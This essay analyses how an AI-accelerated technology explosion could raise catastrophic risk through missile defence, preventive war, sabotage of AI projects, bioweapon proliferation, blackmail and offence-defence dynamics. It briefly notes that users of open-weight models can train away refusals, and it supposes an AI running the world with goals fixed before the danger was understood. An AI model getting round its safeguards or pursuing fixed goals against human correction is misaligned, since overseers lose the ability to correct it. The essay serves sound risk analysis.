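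Even a low error rate would leave many defects in an object built atom by atom. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 176 billion atoms, so a machine that misplaced one atom in a million would leave about 176,000 defects in it. Ribosomes have a much higher error rate, inserting a wrong amino acid roughly once in every few thousand, but cells can destroy faulty proteins and make new ones. A factory of Drexler's kind would need very low error rates or some way to find and discard bad parts.

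Scientists can already place individual atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM used a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. But these microscopes move atoms one at a time, and as of 2026 nobody appears to have built a machine that can make useful quantities of material with such precision, let alone one that can also copy itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point to synthetic biology as another possible route. Biologists are learning to redesign proteins and hope to eventually engineer all the machinery around the ribosome. Their understanding is still limited. In 2016, a team led by Craig Venter reported making a bacterium with a stripped-down genome, but did not know what 149 of the 473 remaining genes did.

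Even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in a technology explosion, and they see limited value in preparing for it now (see "What cannot be left to later AI"). The state of the field supports their view, because engineers have no crude version in use to improve, and each generation of tools would have to build the next. As in the pessimistic model of research, progress would have to wait for experiments. But AI could simulate many reactions and discard the hopeless ones, so the delay might be much shorter than for human researchers.

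### Weapons that nobody has foreseen

MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that their list leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, which might be most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise end their list of superweapons with "unknown unknowns". Other weapons are speculative but already foreseen. *AI and Cheap Weapons* mentions antimatter bombs and neutrino beams that could disable nuclear warheads from the other side of the planet. Nobody can build these weapons, but physicists can describe how they would work. An unforeseen weapon would probably depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

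To show how large this category might be, MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that in 1925, even someone trying hard to predict the main challenges of the next century could not have come close to foreseeing many of them. This may be true of the computer or the internet, but it is less true of weapons. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (1924), Winston Churchill wondered about a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, pilotless flying machines carrying explosives, and diseases that armies would spread deliberately. His essay anticipated three of the four technologies that MacAskill and Moorhouse chose a century later.

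Still, a government could hardly have made plans from these predictions. Wells imagined bombs that went on exploding for days, and Churchill gave no dates or probabilities. Physicists had not yet discovered the neutron or nuclear fission, so they couldn't calculate whether an atomic bomb would work. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the leading physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a chain reaction. A newspaper reader in 1925 had no good way to tell that Wells's bomb deserved more attention than the many other inventions in popular fiction.

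Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, describes an attempt to measure how often such predictions come true. He commissioned the study from the research firm Arb while he was one of the heads of the funder Open Philanthropy. Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions, and Karnofsky looked at those that reached at least 30 years ahead. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories, which avoids selecting people for having guessed right. Asimov was right about half the time, with some surprisingly detailed successes. Clarke did about as well on easier predictions, and Heinlein was right about 35% of the time.

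Karnofsky calls the record of futurists mediocre but not hopeless, and Leech (2022), a researcher at Arb, reached much the same verdict in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed past predictions in detail, disagrees. In *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he considers the record quite bad and counts it against long-range forecasting today. The dispute is hard to settle because a hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were, since anyone can score 100% with predictions as safe as "there will still be wars".

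Hit rates also don't measure the share of important inventions that forecasters miss, which is what matters for unforeseen weapons. Suppose a futurist makes ten predictions and five come true, while a hundred important inventions appear. The futurist has a hit rate of 50% but has foreseen only 5% of the inventions. The Arb study that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite measures only the hit rate. A good hit rate would be a reason to take the known dangers seriously, but it wouldn't show how many others remain unforeseen.

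The idea that something unknown may be dangerous gives little guidance by itself, because it is always true and would justify stopping any research. The same reasoning applies to unknown inventions that might protect people.

Faster progress makes the idea more useful. Suppose a dangerous surprise currently appears once every 20 years and a government takes two years to respond, so it spends a tenth of its time responding to surprises. If progress became ten times as fast, a new surprise would appear every two years, and the government would always be responding to one. This is a reason to shorten the response, for instance by employing people who can assess a strange discovery quickly and by keeping some money uncommitted. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue for improving decision-making in general, since it would help with dangers that nobody has identified.

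Governments can sometimes act on a danger they understand only in outline. In June 1925, they signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war before any country had a large arsenal of them. The ban covered even organisms that nobody had yet studied. But the protocol didn't forbid developing such weapons, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, went on to use them in China. No government proposed a similar rule for atomic bombs, which Wells had described eleven years earlier but no physicist could yet assess.

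## Why states or small groups might use such weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several states have enough of them to kill millions of people. The risk from destructive technologies therefore depends on whether anyone wants to use them, as well as on whether they exist. Nuclear states hold back largely because they expect retaliation. Small groups may have no territory to retaliate against, but hardly any group that wanted to kill on a huge scale has had the means. A technology explosion could make states less afraid of retaliation and make it easier for small groups to get such weapons.

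### Missile defence and the fear of a first strike

The missile shield that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about would only have to stop the warheads that survive a first strike to take away a rival's second-strike capability. Suppose a state has 500 warheads and its enemy's shield stops 90% of incoming warheads. If the state fires first, 50 warheads get through. If the enemy fires first and destroys 90% of the arsenal, the state has only 50 warheads left to launch, and five get through. The prospect of losing five cities would still deter most governments. To have an even chance of stopping all 50, the shield would need a 98.6% chance of stopping each one.

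A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. A state may build a shield only for protection, but the shield would still take away its rival's power to retaliate. If the rival is tempted to attack before the shield is ready, the state building it has a reason to attack even sooner.

The United States is having this argument about Golden Dome, as the nationwide missile defence that President Trump ordered work on in January 2025 is now known. Henry Obering, a former director of the US Missile Defense Agency, makes the case for it in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026). He says the current homeland system has 44 interceptors and can handle only a small attack, such as one from North Korea. Russia has more than 500 long-range missiles, some of which can carry several warheads. Obering thinks cheaper rocket launches,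 better sensors and AI have made it practical to station interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles within minutes of launch. He wants enemies to have no confidence that any attack would succeed.

In *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, Panda (2026) argues that a nationwide missile shield would make nuclear war more likely. He expects rivals to respond by investing in their nuclear forces and in ways around the defences. He would protect only selected sites, such as early-warning radars, command centres and submarine ports. Defences like these help a country retaliate but do little to stop its enemies from retaliating.

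The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit* (2025) also calls the plan dangerous. *Why Golden Dome for America*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, says the case for the project is strong but the administration has largely failed to make it and has released little information. This lack of information adds to the risk, because rivals that know little about a shield have to plan as if it will work.

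Obering presents the cyber and electronic weapons in his design as a way to prevent an attack by stopping missiles before they leave the ground. They might alarm a rival more than the interceptors would, because a state planning a first strike would want the same tools.

So far, rivals have responded to missile defence by building new weapons. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances underwater, out of reach of any missile shield. This response is expensive and dangerous, but much milder than a first strike. Russia has had more than twenty years to develop Poseidon, and a technology explosion would give rivals much less time to respond.

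### Sudden shifts in power

A state might also start a war because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist Graham Allison, who popularised the term Thucydides' Trap, counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to overtake a leading one, and 12 ended in war. Historians dispute his choice of cases, and neither of his two cases from the nuclear age led to war.

Wars are destructive, so two states should normally be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained that they might fail because a state that is growing stronger cannot reliably promise not to use its new strength to demand more. Robert Powell later showed how this problem could explain many kinds of war.

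A simple example shows how it works. Two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p* and a war later with probability *p′*. The winner keeps everything in both periods. If *δ* (delta) is the weight that the declining state gives to the second period and *c* is the cost of war, fighting now is worth

p + δp − c

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer now is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival will be stronger and will offer only *p′*, the share that a war would then bring on average (leaving aside the cost of that later war). Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δp′, and the declining state prefers war when

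p + δ(p − p′) > 1 + c

If *p* is 0.8, *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.1. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 1.34, and the state fights even if its rival offers it everything today. If its chance will fall only to 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.89 and it keeps the peace. It fights whenever its chance will fall below about 0.47.

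Speed matters because a slow decline gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain. Suppose instead that they divide something worth 1 every year, with no end date, and that each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before. The future is then worth ten times as much as in the two-period example, so a fall one-tenth as large, about 3.3 percentage points in the first year, is enough to cause war. A decline from 0.8 to 0.2 spread evenly over thirty years is 2 points a year, which is slow enough for peace to hold, but if the same decline takes three years, the declining state fights at once.

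Fast growth could produce shifts of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of two economies on the same accelerating path, one a step ahead of the other. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's at one point and about 150 times as large one step later. The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating, which may not happen. If it does, a small lead in AI could become an enormous lead in industry before the two governments have reached any agreement.

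The bargaining example leaves out nuclear retaliation. In the two-period version, the left-hand side can never exceed 1.9, so no shift in power can make war worthwhile once the cost of war is above 0.9. The loss of several cities would surely exceed that. Suppose retaliation would add an invented cost of 20. The state whose chances are about to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then attack only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 1.2%. Missile defence and a shift in power are therefore more dangerous together than separately, because a shield that seemed to make retaliation very unlikely would make preventive war attractive again.

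The example also assumes that both governments know the odds, which they would struggle to estimate while technology was changing so fast. It leaves out allies and ways of slowing a rival without war. Real leaders have sometimes been more cautious than the formula implies. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals went on to build large arsenals.

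### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The best-known worry concerns submarines, the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040, detection would then be as advanced as it otherwise would have been in about 2130. The last of the submarines that the US Navy is now buying would not yet have gone on its first patrol in 2040, and its planned retirement is roughly fifty years before 2130.

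The scenario is an illustration rather than a prediction, but the paper does point to a possible mechanism. Superconductors are very sensitive to the magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull, but they need extreme cold. AI has shown some promise in the search for versions that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even a better sensor would not guarantee that submarines could be found, because research on hiding them would speed up too.

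Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree among themselves in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how much advanced AI would change the balance between nuclear states. In his chapter, James Fearon thinks it would leave nuclear deterrence intact. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation. If there were 100 targets and each strike had an independent 99% chance of success, the attacker would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. Each strike would need about a 99.99% chance of success to reduce the chance of any target surviving to 1.2%. Fearon adds that even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate these odds, because it would have no real tests to learn from.

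Defenders could respond in many ways, even without advanced AI. They could build decoys, disconnect their command systems from outside networks, or choose their moves at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, a country could keep its missile submarines in a large lake like Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. A state that expected its enemy to build a perfect missile shield could smuggle nuclear bombs into that enemy's territory in advance. He concludes that even a huge economic lead wouldn't let one nuclear state conquer another, and points out that North Korea is quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy.

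Some of these remedies would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city might explode by accident, and nobody could recall a missile that accepted no signals after launch. Fearon accepts that a new arms race could be costly and risky. His argument is also weaker on timing, since a navy may need decades to replace its submarines. But an attacker would also have to build sensors and weapons, which at ordinary industrial speeds would take years and be hard to hide. An AI-assisted strike that reliably disarmed a major nuclear power therefore seems unlikely, though it is much easier to imagine a period in which one government feared such a strike.

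In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, one centered on fear, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what AI can do. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what a rival's AI can do, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. A fast race would reduce the danger Kreps describes only if the competitors shared what they knew, and states that feared each other would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

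### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals would expect them to disable the project. The rivals would first spy on it. They could then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often and, if that didn't work, openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyber weapons. Missile strikes on the data centres would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would be a last resort.

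The three authors think this situation already exists, because AI projects are so vulnerable. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it. But the authors want states to maintain the standoff deliberately. Governments would make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, put large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. The authors don't intend the standoff to last for decades, but hope it would push states towards verifiable agreements.

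The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A government can usually tell when a nuclear attack has happened, and retaliation does irreversible damage. Saboteurs would have to act before the dangerous AI existed, relying on intelligence about how close it was. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty monitoring that progress precisely. The saboteurs could therefore attack a project that was still harmless, or strike so late that the AI might already be in use. A developer with good backups could also recover from many attacks, so its rivals would have to keep repeating them.

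Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but a state that can't identify the saboteur can't threaten it with punishment. Mueller also points out that some attacks on AI would cost very little, so an attacker might try even if the chance of success were tiny. Open attacks would be easier to attribute, but they could trigger the major war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy their work, in which case sabotage would destroy something it wanted.

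Fearon's conclusion challenges the idea that a state can credibly threaten a rival with sabotage. If a state with nuclear weapons can survive even when its rival has much better AI, it has little reason to risk war over a data centre. The threat is believable only if leaders think falling behind would be intolerable.

That belief depends partly on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe a leader and a weaker state that will always be behind. If AI improves gradually as developers spend more on computing power, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a new system could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker state has a much stronger reason to attack first. The reasoning is the same as in the bargaining example, but the target is a data centre. Sabotage is therefore most tempting when the stakes are highest and the evidence is hardest to interpret.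 This makes Hendrycks and colleagues more convincing about what frightened governments might do than about how to keep the peace.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Deterrence does little to restrain people who don't expect to survive or who think nobody will identify them. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

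Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no global authority can reliably solve problems between states. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them. By devastation, Bostrom means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

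He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups or individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear explosives that anyone could make at home |
| 2a | Powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear first strike with little risk of retaliation |
| 2b | Many people gain by doing a little harm each, and the harm adds up | A much worse version of global warming |
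| 0 | A discovery has a hidden danger and causes disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Missile defence might create the danger of safe first strikes, and waste heat from fusion would be an example of type 2b. Mirror bacteria might have belonged to type 0 if scientists had made them before anyone recognised the danger. Now that the danger is known, they are closer to type 1, though making them is still far too difficult for a small group.

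Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the urn contains no black ball, since humanity was simply lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. He doesn't claim to have shown that there is one. The hypothesis is difficult to test, because no number of safe inventions rules out a dangerous one later. It is mainly useful for showing that the same technology can be tolerable or disastrous depending on how many people can use it. For type 1, Bostrom considers surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone preparing an attack, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the same tools could help an authoritarian government identify dissenters.

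### When many people could carry out an attack

Suppose *N* people or groups could each carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has the same small chance *p* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten capable actors and a *p* of one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.1%. With ten thousand capable actors, it is 63%. The chance rises because more people have the means, even though nobody has become more violent. This calculation is why Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using biological weapons than about states doing so. States face retaliation and have to protect their own populations from the disease. He thinks it is obvious that if everyone could make a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one person would try.

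The historical record suggests that the numbers in this example are too high for the world so far. If 10,000 biologists had earned doctorates in the United States each year since 2001, which is roughly the current rate, they would by now have worked a combined three million years or so as qualified scientists. None is known to have killed large numbers of people with a pathogen, so each scientist's yearly chance of carrying out such an attack is very unlikely to be above one in a million. At one in a million, 10,000 capable actors would create about a 1% chance of an attack each year, and it would take a million actors to reach 63%.

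The biologists' record is reassuring about biologists, but it doesn't show whether they were unwilling to attack or unable to. Most people with a doctorate in biology couldn't start a pandemic (see "Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria"). They have also spent years building careers that an attack would destroy. AI could give similar skills to people who already wanted to do harm, and the biologists' record is little evidence of how those people would act.

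The independence assumption is also doubtful. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, good policing or some shared technical obstacle stops everyone, and in the tenth year each of the ten thousand actors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The average is still one attack a year, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls from 63% to 10%, and the bad years bring about ten attacks each. Shared obstacles therefore concentrate attacks in fewer years, so a long quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

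Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had a great deal of money and tried several biological and chemical weapons. The sarin injured more than 5,000 people. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes the cult's failures to a poor understanding of its weapons. If that is right, the same ignorance spoiled every attempt, and better advice might have improved them all. The essay also claims that technical help would have made the weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier, but that is a guess, and it takes little account of the cult's trouble in carrying out attacks. The case proves that a group with money and laboratories can want to kill indiscriminately, but one such group in decades is too few to estimate how common they are.

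AI could similarly cause would-be attackers to fail or succeed together. If thousands of people relied on the same model, a mistake in its advice would mislead all of them, and a new version that corrected it would help all of them on the same day.

### How quickly capability spreads

The number of capable actors depends on how long the most powerful AI stays under its developers' control. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the numerical values that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Users can train away its refusals, and the developer can't take back downloaded copies.

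In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on general measures of ability. If dangerous skills followed the same pattern, safeguards on closed models would delay general access to a new skill by about four months, which is much less time than governments usually need to pass a law or replace equipment.

The delay for dangerous skills could be longer than four months. General tests mostly measure coding, mathematics and reasoning, and a model that catches up on those may still be behind in specialised biology, especially if its developers left hazardous material out of the training data. Some of the newest models also need expensive computers, though the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. But a thief who copied a closed model would not have to wait at all. Four months is also only an estimate of how fast expert advice spreads.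 Weapons would probably spread more slowly, because a downloaded model doesn't supply materials or practical skill.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* emphasises that this spread can happen without anyone intending it. A company might improve a model's biology skills to help medical researchers, or its hacking skills to help clients test their security, and an attacker could use the same skills. Withholding these skills would also withhold their benefits, so limits are hard to justify before an attack has happened.

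### Blackmail

Blackmail gives more people a reason to build catastrophic weapons. Few people want to kill millions, but many more want money or power, which they can get with such a weapon if others believe they will use it.

Suppose a group demands $1 billion and threatens an attack that would cost $1 trillion, and the government thinks there is a 1% chance that the threat is real. The expected loss is $10 billion, so paying looks cheap. But payment would encourage imitators, and paying twenty more demands of the same size would cost $20 billion, twice the expected loss from the first threat. Governments therefore have good reason to refuse in public, although a frightened one might still pay in secret.

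A blackmailer has to convince the victim that the weapon works and that refusal will bring an attack. The victim also has to believe that paying will end the threat, which is hard when a group that can copy a pathogen can hand over one sample and keep another. These problems have probably made such blackmail unattractive so far, but AI might make it easier to convince victims that refusal will bring an attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let people make commitments that they can't later revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction. A state could use such a commitment to deter attackers, and a blackmailer could use one to prove that refusal would trigger an attack automatically. A mistake in the system that detects refusals could then cause a catastrophe that nobody chose.

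Fearon argues that nuclear states can resist blackmail by other states on matters of vital interest because they can threaten back. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has had no noticeable success in forcing it to give up its nuclear programme. Threatening back requires knowing whom to threaten, so this defence is much weaker against a hidden group.

Isolated governments might use the same kind of threat to protect themselves. *AI and Cheap Weapons* suggests that a government that couldn't obtain nuclear weapons might develop mirror bacteria as a deterrent, ready for release if anyone invaded. The threat would be hard to believe, because releasing the bacteria would probably kill the government's own people too. But the government would still have to keep the bacteria in a laboratory, and an accidental release could do as much damage as a deliberate attack.

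## Whether defences keep up and whether speed raises total risk

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that a technology explosion would raise the yearly risk of catastrophe. Whether total risk would also rise depends mainly on defences, and on how much of the work of protecting people speeds up with research.

### Yearly risk and total risk

In the earlier example, the risk is 0.1% a year for a century, or 1% a year if the same progress takes a decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100 in the slow case and 1 − 0.99^10 in the fast one, about 9.5% either way. Fitting the same progress into less time therefore leaves the total risk about the same by itself.

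Speed does change who bears the risk. Someone with 40 years left to live faces about a 4% chance of catastrophe in the slow century, but the whole 9.5% in the fast decade. In the fast decade, that person would also benefit from a century's worth of new medicine. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions as a reason to favour speed that advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

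The calculation assumes that each new technology brings a fixed risk, however quickly it arrives. Bostrom calls this a step risk or transition risk because it comes from moving into a new state, whereas a state risk grows with the time spent in a state. An entry on the EA Forum gives the example of asteroids, which are more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Faster progress lowers total risk if it ends a state risk sooner. If a nuclear standoff carries a risk of 0.1% a year until some invention ends it, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% if the invention takes a century and 1% if it takes a decade.

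According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the risk of the transition to it. This was a large part of why he didn't welcome faster progress in computer hardware. Natural dangers give little reason to hurry, since *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. The state risks worth escaping quickly are man-made, such as those from nuclear arsenals, and are much harder to estimate.

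### How long a weapon goes unanswered

Somebody has to invent a defence, and then people have to manufacture it, approve it and put it into use. AI might speed up the invention a great deal and the rest hardly at all. A simple model shows why this matters. Let *s* be the speed of research compared with today and Δ (delta) the years of research, at today's pace, that it takes to invent a defence. *L* is the number of calendar years it takes to deploy the defence, and *D* is the years of research until attackers can use the weapon. If work on both sides starts together, attackers are ready after D/s years and the defence is in place after Δ/s + L years. The period of exposure is the difference:

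exposure = Δ/s + L − D/s

If the result is negative, the defence is ready first and there is no exposure.

Suppose Δ is 10 years, *L* is 3 and *D* is 12. At today's speed, attackers are ready after 12 years and the defence after 13, so exposure lasts one year. If research becomes ten times as fast, attackers are ready after 1.2 years and the defence after 4, so exposure lasts 2.8 years. But if attackers already have the weapon, *D* is 0 and the same speed-up shortens exposure from 13 years to 4.

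| Research years until attackers are ready | Exposure at today's speed | Research ten times as fast | Research and deployment ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 years | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| 12 | 1 year | 2.8 years | 0.1 years |
| 20 | none | 2 years | none |

The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and its result depends on deployment staying at its ordinary pace. If deployment sped up as much as research, faster progress would never lengthen exposure. In the 12-year example, deployment would have to take 1.2 years instead of three to stop a tenfold speed-up from lengthening exposure.

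As research gets faster, exposure to every weapon approaches *L*, whether it was initially longer or shorter. In the 20-year example, a slow world would have its defence ready seven years before the weapon arrives, so it would never face the danger.

The effect on total risk therefore depends on the mix of existing and future weapons. With these numbers, a tenfold speed-up removes nine years of exposure to a weapon that attackers already have and adds 1.8 years of exposure to each weapon that is 12 years away. If all the weapons were equally dangerous, five new ones would cancel out the gain from one old one. If there were ten new weapons, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe per year of exposure, their combined risk would rise from about 10% to about 25%.

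If clinical trials held defence research to only three times today's speed, exposure in the 12-year example would be 5.1 years. If defenders didn't start until the weapon appeared, exposure would be 13 years at today's speed and 4 years in the fast world, however many years away the weapon had been. Speed is therefore most harmful to a society that would otherwise have prepared in time. Some weapons may have no adequate defence, as Adamala and colleagues fear is true of mirror bacteria. Faster defence research wouldn't help against those, so people could only try to stop anyone from making them.

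### Whether richer societies become safer

Economists have asked a broader version of this question, in which progress brings safety as well as danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They begin by assuming that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then e^(−X), where

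X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which the world passes through that level. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and so halves *X*. If *X* is 0.1, doubling the speed lowers the risk of eventual catastrophe from 9.5% to 4.9%.

If the yearly risk never falls far enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, so faster progress can't make the outcome worse. Stopping progress wouldn't prevent catastrophe either, because a world that stayed at today's level of technology would face today's risks forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning the world to 1924 would largely force people to relive the nuclear standoffs.

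As they point out themselves, the argument applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. In their counterexample, technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and tools that improve with calendar time make it safer. If we set the starting risk at 5% a year, the yearly risk after *t* years is 5% × A/(1 + t)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is 9.5%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the risk is about 60% in the first century and catastrophe is eventually certain. Safety improvements that depend on calendar time play the same role here as *L* does in the exposure model.

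Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reason for optimism is that richer societies can afford more safety. In their model, a government can reduce risk by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for disease surveillance. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α · x^β, with β larger than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same. Then *x* halves, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × (½)² = ½. A poor society may not be willing to make that sacrifice. A rich one has more to lose and gains less from extra consumption, so risk could rise at first and later fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have proposed that pollution follows it too.

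In an earlier version of the model, consumption raised risk. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption. In the 2024 model, technology can raise risk directly, which addresses this objection.

A harder problem is that the model assumes a single planner who understands the danger. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier version, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive a society to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. The nuclear arms race fits this objection well, since two of the world's most powerful economies led it. Another difficulty, raised in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), is that an AI running the world might underestimate the risk and do too little about it if its goals became fixed before anyone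 realised that growth was dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't show that growing at ten times today's rate would be safe, because that could still exceed the safest rate. Their optimism also depends on governments turning new wealth into effective protection, and a decade may not be long enough for that.

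### What happens when both sides invest more

Defences usually vary in strength, and both attackers and defenders can put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides increase their investments together. In fields such as hacking, cheap AI labour would be roughly equivalent to such an increase.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking starts with a program that has a fixed number of undiscovered flaws. Both sides search for them at random, and an attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine. If each finds 50, the attacker has on average 25 usable flaws. If each finds 90, the average falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, there are none. So when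 both sides search more, it helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. An attacker can concentrate on the gaps in a thin line of troops, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps.

The pattern is bound to appear if several conditions hold, including that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and that they win wherever they have covered one fully. It could also arise in other ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defences could cover every point, since huge numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. If defenders fire two interceptors at every missile, each with an 80% chance of hitting it, then on average 4 missiles out of 100 get through, and 40 out of 1,000, so the attacker gains when both sides build more. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover around a target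 and attack several enemies in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

They leave pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests that a defence's value would depend heavily on whether it works against many organisms at once. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, so an attacker can choose another, while clean indoor air should help against most airborne pathogens.

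The model suggests that the long-run prospects for software are good, especially since Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders gain if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. But it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Many operators of power and water systems leave known flaws unrepaired for years, so for them the slow step is repair. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although AI systems now write a great deal of code.

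### The objection that no single balance exists

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that people who want to make the world "defence-dominant" misunderstand the offence-defence balance, which depends on who is fighting whom, with what and for what purpose. In the essay's main example, a country builds walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls now contain the disease, so the second neighbour can use the weapons more safely.

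The essay also proposes a way to combine the balances when either of two rivals might attack first. If attacking would require country A to spend three times what country B spends on defence, but would require B to spend only a sixth of what A spends on defence, the product of the two ratios is 3 × 1/6, or a half. The essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack when the product is below one.

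A result below one shows that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one of the countries, but not necessarily for both. Suppose attack costs A 3 and defence costs it 60, while attack costs B 10 and defence costs it 1. The two ratios are the same as before, but attack is cheaper than defence only for A. Even one such country is worrying, because one frightened government can start a war.

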